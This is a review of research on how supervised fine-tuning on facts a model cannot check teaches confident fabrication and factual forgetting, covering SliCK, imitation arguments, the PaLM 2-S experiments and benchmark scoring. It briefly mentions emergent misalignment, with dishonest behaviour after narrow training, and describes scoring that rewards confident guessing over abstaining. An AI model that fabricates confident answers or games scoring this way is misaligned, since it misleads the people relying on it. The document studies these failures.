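# What language models learn about how to behave from fine-tuning data they cannot check

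## What does it mean for a model to be unable to check its training data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. Most of the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights without documents or search, comes from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers pair prompts with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers.

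Factual answers in training data also show a model how to answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, point out that SFT teaches a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to state a claim. If the training set includes a confident, detailed biography of a chemist the model knew nothing about, the model may learn the chemist's birthplace, but it may also learn to state a specific birthplace for anyone. Two groups of experiments address what a model learns from such data and how broadly it generalizes. In one, researchers train models on unfamiliar facts or wrong answers and count the errors that follow. In the other, they train models on a narrow dataset, such as bad medical advice, and find harmful or dishonest behavior on unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment.

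### What the training step does

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write out the usual objective. For a prompt x with answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training maximises the sum, over all examples and all answer tokens, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the log-probability that the model gives to each answer token, given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens. Its negative is the next-token loss, which training reduces. Suppose the prompt is "Where is Paris located?" and the answer is "France", treated as one token. A model that gives "France" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. A model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and the algorithm changes the weights to make "France" more probable.

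The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends only on how probable the model found the answer, not on whether the answer is true or whether the model had any grounds for it. A large loss means the answer was improbable, but a falsehood, a true fact missing from the model's earlier training and an odd turn of phrase can all be improbable. A person who reads a surprising claim can look it up or reserve judgement. Ordinary SFT has no such step, and *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "indiscriminate learning". The inability to check therefore has two parts. The weights may hold nothing that would confirm a claim, and SFT would still train the model towards the claim even if the weights held something that contradicted it.

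A model may reproduce an unfamiliar answer only after many epochs, or passes through the training set. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained their model for 50 epochs, long enough for it to reproduce every answer in the set.

Experiments also differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where the trained matrices B and A are d × r and r × k. The rank r is small, often in single digits. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and a rank-4 adapter about 98,000.

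Researchers disagree about whether LoRA therefore learns less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) cites findings on both sides. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that it does, while Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that it matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers enough layers. Tan and colleagues measured the difference in bits by training adapters to memorise random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from storing information about those particular strings. Full fine-tuning of a tiny model with 2.2 million weights stored 3.95 bits per trainable weight, while LoRA adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4, depending on their rank and the layers they modified. The shortfall per weight is modest, but an adapter stores much less in total because it has far fewer trainable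 weights.

Gekhman and colleagues updated every weight. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of answers that a model disbelieves, used only LoRA. The training method is one possible reason for any differences in their results.

SFT in particular raises the problem because it can train a model to produce words it would never have come up with. Tan and colleagues also showed this by planting two-digit secrets in the answers of some training records and training the same adapter with either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards good answers among those the model itself samples. SFT stored 92% of the secret bits. GRPO stored none, because it cannot reward a secret the model never samples.

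### Where such content comes from

Ordinary fine-tuning datasets can contain claims that a model cannot check. Gekhman and colleagues note that SFT answers usually come from human annotators or other language models, and either may have facts that the trained model lacks. A human expert may draw on years in a field, while a large model that writes answers for a small one has a bigger store of facts. Tan and colleagues list clinical notes, customer conversations and proprietary code among the data people use to fine-tune adapters, little of which was ever on the public web. Developers also fine-tune deployed models on facts that are new or have changed since pretraining ended.

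Becker and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, could not consistently recall about a fifth of the knowledge claims in a general-purpose instruction set. They split the crowd-sourced answers to 3,468 English prompts into single claims and tested the model on each claim that called for knowledge. A larger model would presumably fail on fewer, but the instruction set was not a collection of obscure facts.

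### Known, unfamiliar, disbelieved

A training example can be easy for one model to confirm and impossible for another, so any classification has to start from the model's state before fine-tuning. Clemente and colleagues sort incoming facts into familiar, novel and dissonant. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" is familiar to a model that already gives that answer. "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan" is novel because Myrthil does not exist. A sentence that gave Darrieux a different mother tongue would be dissonant. This report calls these known, unfamiliar and disbelieved examples. An unfamiliar example has an answer that the model does not produce, however the question is worded. A disbelieved example contradicts an answer the model already favours.

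Clemente and colleagues distinguished their three groups using simple classifiers on GPT-2's activations and gradients. This suggests that the network's internals partly reflect the distinction, although GPT-2 is small and very old, and the classifiers may have identified the novel sentences by their made-up names.

"Belief" here means a measured preference. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the trained answer and the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores a statement as more or less true based on the model's internal activations. One of their sample answers puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, which almost any language model's earlier training data would strongly contradict.

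Training answers about the same subject can be unfamiliar to a model or contradict what it has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A model may have plenty of information about Obama but not his birthplace, in which case "Honolulu" is unfamiliar. If the model already has Honolulu, an invented training answer of "London" replaces a fact instead of adding one. Partly for this reason, they used real questions that their model could not answer instead of fake facts.

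Whether a claim is true is separate from whether a model can check it. Becker and colleagues observe that a model's knowledge can include false beliefs, so a claim the model accepts may be wrong and one it rejects may be right. If a country changed its prime minister after pretraining ended, the new name is true but contradicts what the model learned, while the old name is false but agrees with it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update like this looks the same to the model as a false fact. Verifying that every line of a dataset is true therefore does not establish which lines the model can confirm.

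### Estimating what a model knows

Most of this research builds on SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method from Gekhman and colleagues. They used it to test PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on EntityQuestions, a set of short questions derived from the database Wikidata. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each opening with a different random set of four solved questions of the same type. With each prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model picks its most probable token at each step, and sixteen answers sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. A question's category depends on the share of greedy answers and the share of sampled answers that match the reference answer.

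| Category | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Sample question | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all | any share | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some, not all | any share | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least one | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

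The last question asks where Benedict is, and the reference answer is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. Each of the ten prompts shows the model four other places with their locations before asking about Benedict. The greedy answers include Louisiana and New Mexico, and the sampled ones include Washington and Texas. None of the 170 answers is Hubbard County, so the shares of correct greedy and sampled answers are both zero, and the example counts as Unknown.

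Those answers also vary, so the model has no settled view about Benedict and the example is simply unfamiliar. If every greedy answer had been "Louisiana", the example would have been closer to disbelieved, but SliCK would still have classified it as Unknown, because its categories depend only on how often the model is right. Distinguishing ignorance from disagreement also requires looking at the model's wrong answers.

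Scoring adds some noise. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so "Minnesota" would have been marked wrong. When they examined 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. A lucky guess can also be counted as correct. For Scott McGrew, a journalist, the greedy answers include "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appears only among the samples, once in 160 tries. That could be a guess, since there are not many common occupations.

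The procedure also varies between papers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used 20 runs per question with three solved examples each, and kept only the two extreme categories.

### Facts a model holds but does not recall

A deeper difficulty is that a model can have an answer and still fail to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained a linear probe on other questions to score answers using the model's hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

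One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability close to zero and never generated it, though it sometimes answered "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. If a thousand samples don't include such an answer, SliCK's 170 samples usually won't either.

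Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using only the behaviour of 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the answer and had it either complete the text or answer a question placed directly after it. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the source text, two in each direction, and required it to get all four right most of the time. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. In models built for such reasoning, turning it on recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed without it.

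These percentages can't be converted into an error rate for SliCK, because Calderon and colleagues use a strict standard for knowing a fact, whereas one correct answer in 170 is enough to take a question out of SliCK's Unknown category. The category also predicts behaviour well. Even after fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. But some training examples labelled Unknown may help the model recall a fact already in its weights instead of adding a new one. This is more likely in recent models, which store more facts.

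### Two failures with one name

Fine-tuning can go wrong on facts in two ways. Fabrication is a specific, confident claim about something the model does not know, such as an unhedged "Louisiana" in reply to the question about Benedict. Factual forgetting is a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model answered correctly before. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate forgetting with Bergadena, an invented city whose name combines Bergamo and Pasadena. After a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it gives the wrong location for Milan, which it had previously placed in Italy.

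Researchers use "hallucination" for both forgetting and fabrication. Kaplan and colleagues use the word only for forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues in effect do the same, but add that a model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact or may still encode it. Becker and colleagues use the word for any generated claim that contradicts the facts, which includes fabrication as well.

The two failures need different tests. Detecting forgetting requires asking the model the same question before and after training. Detecting fabrication requires asking a question the model can't answer from what it knows, and checking whether it abstains by saying "I don't know" or declining to give a specific answer. A model should abstain when asked about Benedict but not when asked about Milan. A single training run could in principle teach it to abstain about Benedict and also make it forget what it knew about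 Milan.

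## Why would imitating a better-informed author teach a model to make things up?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to name a state for Benedict when it has no idea where Benedict is, even if every answer in its training set is true. The usual explanation is that SFT is a form of imitation, known as behaviour cloning. SFT trains the model to write what an author wrote, and the author may have known things that the model doesn't.

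In an April talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) argued that behaviour cloning alone can't solve hallucination. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained network as a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. Training a model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to report a fact it already has. "Solo" is also a correct answer when the question is the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, but if the model never stored that title, the example trains it to answer without having the relevant fact.

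Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't cover summaries and translations, where the facts are in the prompt, or fiction. Written out, it has four premises:

1. SFT pushes the model to give each answer the probability with which the author would write it, given the prompt.
2. The author's answers depend on some facts that are neither in the prompt nor in the model's weights.
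3. The author writes with the confidence of someone who has those facts, and nothing in the data marks which facts they were.
4. The model applies what it learns to new questions, instead of only memorising the training answers.

When a new question calls for a fact the model lacks, the model will write the kind of specific, confident answer the author would have written, but it will guess the fact.

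If the fourth premise fails, Goldberg says, the model only memorises one question and its answer, which does little harm or good. But developers fine-tune models so that they will generalise, and when they do, Goldberg writes, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". "Lie" is a bit strong, since the model need not represent its answer as false. Developers can't easily leave out the harmful examples, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

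### What the best imitator does

Call the prompt x, the answer a and the hidden fact h. The imitator with the lowest possible loss gives each answer the probability

P(a | x) = Σₕ P(a | x, h) · P(h | x)

The sum is over every possible value of the hidden fact h. P(a | x, h) is how often the author would write a if the fact were h, and P(h | x) is the probability that the imitator gives to h. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the same sum for an agent that imitates an expert. It notes that drawing an action from the resulting distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of h and then doing what the expert would do if h were true. The imitator therefore guesses a fact and then speaks as if it had seen it.

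Suppose the question is which country a minor painter came from. The learner gives Portugal 40%, Spain 30%, Italy 20% and France 10%, and these probabilities match how often each country is the answer to such questions. The author knows every painter's country and always states it, so P(a | x, h) is 1 for the right country and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". The learner that imitates this author therefore answers Portugal 40% of the time, Spain 30% and so on. Its answer is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so it is wrong 70% of the time and never says "I don't know".

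Other ways of answering produce fewer errors, but SFT penalises them:

| How the learner answers | Average loss | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its guesses | 1.28 | 70% | 0% |
| Abstains half the time, otherwise the same | 1.97 | 35% | 50% |
| Portugal 97% of the time, each other country 1% | 2.78 | 61% | 0% |
| Always abstains | infinite | 0% | 100% |

If the first learner answered greedily, it would always say Portugal. It would be wrong 60% of the time and still never abstain.

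The learner's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 40% probability are right 40% of the time. But its sentences don't state these probabilities, so the uncertainty shows only when someone asks the same question repeatedly and gets different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

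The problem remains even if the author sometimes abstains. If the author writes "I don't know" for 5% of painters, a model that imitates the author as well as possible also abstains 5% of the time, on the kinds of painter the author found obscure. It does this regardless of how many painters the model itself doesn't know.

The argument that Goldberg says "provably holds" is correct for an ideal imitator, but it doesn't guarantee that a real network will behave like one after a few passes through a few thousand examples.

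### Taking a guess as evidence

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind show that a second error follows from the first. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was inside. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, even though the true chance is one half, because the opened box always contained the prize in the records.

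The location of the prize is a confounder because it both caused the expert's choice and determines whether the chosen box contains the prize. The expert's choice was therefore evidence about the location, but the model's own choice is not. In the notation of causal inference, the model computes P(prize | a) = 1 when it should compute P(prize | do(a)) = ½, where do(a) means the choice is an intervention from outside the recorded process.

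A biography has the same structure. Once the model has written that the painter was Portuguese, it predicts the next sentence from texts whose authors knew that their subject was Portuguese. Training in Lisbon becomes likely, then perhaps a Lisbon gallery, and the passage ends up detailed and consistent but wrong. Kalai and colleagues give an example that at least looks similar. They asked DeepSeek's R1 model only for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and it gave a false title and added that the dissertation was from Harvard in 2005. Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

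Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the model can observe what the expert knew, which is why Goldberg exempts tasks based on a supplied text. Ortega and colleagues also show that a suitable training signal can teach a model to treat its own outputs as interventions, but ordinary SFT scores only the author's words.

### Authors who know less, and models that copy models

Imitating an author who knows less than the model can teach it to abstain on questions it could answer. Suppose the model knows that the painter was Portuguese and the author, who doesn't, writes "I don't know". The author's answer is the same whatever h is, so the model's knowledge of h drops out of the sum, and the best imitator abstains too. Schulman made a similar point about mistaken authors, whose incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold what it knows. One dataset can easily teach a model to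 make things up about one subject and hold back on another, for example if its author is an expert in medicine but vague about law.

The model may lack the author's intermediate steps rather than a fact about the world. An author who works out 17 × 24 on paper and records only "408" creates the same difficulty for a model that can't do the multiplication in one step.

The argument applies to the common practice of building cheap chatbots by training a small model on a large one's answers. Schulman predicted that the small model, which has fewer facts, would learn to hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that it may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the large model could not.

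In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of imitation by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone, and 98–99% after imitation, the same as for ChatGPT. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, where ChatGPT scored 31, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 after imitation and the 13B model's from 20 to 15.

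The imitators acquired ChatGPT's confidence without its knowledge, as the argument predicts. The drop in their scores is weaker evidence, because accuracy scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the test. When they trained instead on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, scores rose to 22 and 27, even though ChatGPT's knowledge advantage was the same. So imitating a better-informed author need not lower overall accuracy, and testing the argument requires looking separately at questions the model can't answer.

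### Would training simply store the fact?

Commenters on Goldberg's note raised several objections. One commenter thought the argument works only if fine-tuning adjusts the last few layers and leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If training updates every weight, it can add "Solo" to those facts, and the model then answers from knowledge.

That is true of *Solo*, and it may be true of low-rank adapters, since Tan and colleagues showed that these can store strings the base model had never seen. But storing a string can take many epochs, and until then each pass trains the model to state something it hasn't stored. Storing one painter's country also doesn't help with the next painter, for whom the learner still has only its probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

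A model might learn to always answer, or to answer only when it knows and otherwise abstain. If the training set contains only facts the model knows, both rules fit it equally well. If the set also includes facts the model doesn't know, the abstaining rule gives the author's answers to those examples a low probability and incurs a large loss. Training on these examples therefore penalises abstaining, the behaviour that would prevent fabrication.

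Still, the objection identifies a real gap. If a network can lower its loss by storing each answer separately, training puts less pressure on it to learn a general habit of guessing. How much of each a real network learns is an empirical question that several later experiments address.

### The InstructGPT results

Another reader of Goldberg's note pointed to published numbers that seem to refute the argument. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in two stages. They first used SFT to train the model on answers written by hired labellers. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates its own answers and a second network, the reward model, scores them by predicting what labellers would prefer. If imitation teaches fabrication and reinforcement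 learning corrects it, the SFT version should make things up more than the final one.

GPT-3 made things up less often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI's post announcing the InstructGPT models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives a hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT version and 17% for InstructGPT. (Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT at 21%.) Another commenter replied that these figures combine models of several sizes, and that SFT hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, 175 billion weights.

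A better reply is that these numbers measure a different kind of hallucination, where a model doing a task such as summarising adds information that isn't in the supplied text. The labeller and the model see the same text, so the model has no hidden fact to guess, and the imitation argument gives no reason to expect SFT to do harm. SFT cut this kind of hallucination by four-fifths, so it is wrong to say that SFT causes hallucination in general.

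Ouyang and colleagues also tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models must answer from memory and that can lead them to repeat popular myths. The scores below are for the 175-billion-weight models with the standard question-and-answer prompt. The last column gives the share of answers that were true but not informative.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative |
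|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% |
| SFT | 27% | 24% |
| InstructGPT | 69% | 2% |

Reinforcement learning helped a great deal here, which is consistent with Schulman and Goldberg's argument. But it was the SFT model that often gave non-committal answers, perhaps because the labellers' own answers were cautious. The gain from reinforcement learning came from more answers that were both true and informative, not from more abstention. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model resists myths, which is different from whether it recognises that it doesn't know a fact. Neither result tests the situation that the argument describes.

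### Pretraining text is uncheckable too

The reader who raised the objection about updating every weight also compared such fine-tuning to pretraining, and assumed that pretraining doesn't teach a model to "lie". But people who write web pages know many things that a model can't confirm, so if the imitation argument is sound, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should already fabricate.

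Kalai and colleagues prove that it should, even if the pretraining text contains no errors. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is to label statements as valid or erroneous when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this labelling: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote errors would therefore be good at recognising them, and where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, it can't be. In its simplest form, the result is

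error rate ≥ 2 × (labelling error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday with 364 wrong dates, |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. If the labels are no better than coin flips, the labelling error rate is one half, so the model's own error rate must be close to 100%.

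Kalai and colleagues derive a more practical bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

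A model already has some tendency to guess before fine-tuning, but SFT can change whose manner it copies. Pretraining text includes forum posts by people who admit they are unsure, whereas a typical set of fine-tuning answers is written in a single voice and includes an answer to every question.

Some researchers conclude that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. It would predict text very badly, so pretraining doesn't produce it, but later training can make a model more like it.

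### Scoring that rewards guessing

Schulman and Goldberg both conclude that this later training has to include reinforcement learning. Schulman argued that SFT can show a model how to express doubt but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a habit of making things up should lower its score in the long run. Goldberg notes that if the model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward. Developers can solve this by first using some SFT to teach the model to abstain, then giving a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstentions and a strongly negative one for errors.

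Whether the model should guess depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while errors and abstentions earn nothing. Naming Portugal then earns 0.4 points on average, so the best policy is always to name Portugal. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under such binary scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that confident guessing survives the training that follows pretraining because developers want good benchmark scores. The incentive is clear enough, but they support the causal claim with this survey, not with an experiment that varies the scoring.

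Human feedback has its own biases. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models inherit that preference. Schulman acknowledged that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, told labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Lin, Gao and colleagues looked for causes of false claims in both SFT and reinforcement learning, and observed that the standard combination of the two often makes models produce more false claims.

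As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and naming Portugal has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At 25%, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should answer.

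## Does training on unfamiliar facts make a model less accurate?

The imitation argument is about an ideal learner, and Gekhman and colleagues tested a real one. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, without documents to consult, and varied how many of the answers it could already give. Accuracy fell, but mostly after the model had trained long enough to learn the unfamiliar answers. Most of the loss was on questions it used to get right.

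### The PaLM 2-S experiment

Every training set had 6,142 questions with answers, covering twelve kinds of question, such as where a place is or whom someone married. Gekhman and colleagues had already sorted the questions with SliCK, and they built sets in which the share of Unknown examples ranged from 0 to 100%. They drew the same percentage of Unknown examples from each kind of question, so the mix of kinds stayed the same. They also removed training examples about subjects that appeared in the test set.

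They compared two versions of each model. The first was saved at the epoch that scored best on a separate set of development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth, a method called early stopping. The second was saved after all 50 epochs, once the model had learned every answer.

Test accuracy fell as the number of unfamiliar examples in the training set rose, and the drop was much larger after 50 epochs than at early stopping. But the size of the set was fixed, so each unfamiliar example replaced a known one. The drop might therefore come from having fewer known examples rather than from any harm done by the unfamiliar ones.

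Gekhman and colleagues tested this by deleting the unfamiliar examples, without replacing them, and training on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the smaller sets were clearly more accurate, and the advantage grew with the number of unfamiliar examples deleted. Models trained only on familiar examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone doesn't explain the damage.

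The length of training matters because PaLM 2-S learned unfamiliar examples much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it could reproduce most of the known answers in its training set but only a small fraction of the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy fell as it learned the remaining unfamiliar ones.

The damage was largest when all 6,142 training examples were unfamiliar:

| Test questions | Number | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
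|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 2,464 | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 2,699 | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 1,856 | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 10,481 | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by 11.7 points. When each row is weighted by its number of questions, the HighlyKnown facts account for a loss of about 9.4 points and the MaybeKnown facts for another 4.2, while small gains on the other two groups offset 1.9. In the early-stopping column, a model trained only on questions it couldn't answer still got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown facts right, so by that point it had probably learned little more than the format.

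### A formula for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recorded the test accuracy of every model after every epoch, along with how many training examples of each sort it had learned by then. They fitted a straight line to these records:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set. U is the number of unfamiliar examples it has learned, divided by the same total. Both are in percentage points.

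If half the examples in a training set are known and half are unfamiliar, then K is 0.5 and U is 0 once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unfamiliar ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. When the model has learned the unfamiliar half too, U is also 0.5, which subtracts 4.15 points and cancels the whole benefit of learning the known half. Accuracy is then 36.4%, slightly below the starting value of 36.9%.

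The accuracy of the model trained on the half-and-half set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula predicts the size of that fall almost exactly, although both of its accuracy figures are about 2.4 points too low. For the wholly unfamiliar set, it predicts 28.6%, but the model scored 25.8%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variance, which makes it a decent summary of the results, but it does not predict accuracy precisely.

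It is also only a correlation. Models learn unfamiliar examples late, so U rises with the length of training, and a line fitted to these records can't fully separate their effects. The deletion experiment is better evidence that the unfamiliar examples are responsible.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded a company. The pattern was the same but weaker, with coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0, and accuracy fell by up to 6 points instead of 14. So training a model on the locations of obscure towns can make it worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to give answers it has no grounds for, though interference between stored facts could also explain the result.

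### Choosing what to train on

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, since it needs only a set of development questions to decide when to stop. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when the training data cover many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. It also doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, because training stops before the model has learned them.

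Deleting the unfamiliar examples removes the need to stop training at the right moment, but someone has to find them first. This is slow with SliCK and would be harder for long answers that mix many claims.

If unfamiliar examples are harmful, it seems natural to go further and train only on the facts the model knows best. Gekhman and colleagues tried this, using sets of 6,142 examples from a single SliCK category, and it wasn't the best choice. The figures are for early stopping:

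| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% |

Training on HighlyKnown facts and training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls only under some prompts, both gave almost perfect accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, MaybeKnown training was almost ten points better. A plausible reason is that the model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly, so they give it little practice at retrieving difficult facts. MaybeKnown examples give it that practice with answers it can still partly confirm.

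The model trained on the natural mixture, which has the same proportions as the full dataset and is about a third unfamiliar, did just as well at early stopping. Its accuracy then fell to 41.8% by epoch 50, while the MaybeKnown model stayed at 43.2%. The WeaklyKnown model fell further, to 35.4%, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts dropped to 73.5%. Training on facts the model sometimes produces can therefore also do harm, and the harm shrinks gradually as the training facts become better known.

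### The effect in other models

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single, now old model. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples and tested on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds, so almost any wrong answer was factual forgetting.

The smallest model reached 93% on the held-out facts within an epoch or two, as it picked up the question-and-answer format. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unfamiliar examples, accuracy held steady, finishing at 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with unfamiliar facts and 95–97% without them, a somewhat smaller loss of about 11 or 12 points.

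Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. On MaybeKnown questions, the 1.5-billion-weight model fell from about 64% to 43%, and the larger ones lost 18 or 19 points. But in the smallest model, the pattern reversed for WeaklyKnown facts. Training only on HighlyKnown examples cut accuracy on them from about 16% to 5%, whereas the mixture with unfamiliar facts left it near 14%. This is another reason not to train only on HighlyKnown examples.

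Ordinary instruction data produced a milder version of the effect. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset whose answers contain facts only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out factual questions ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where it started.

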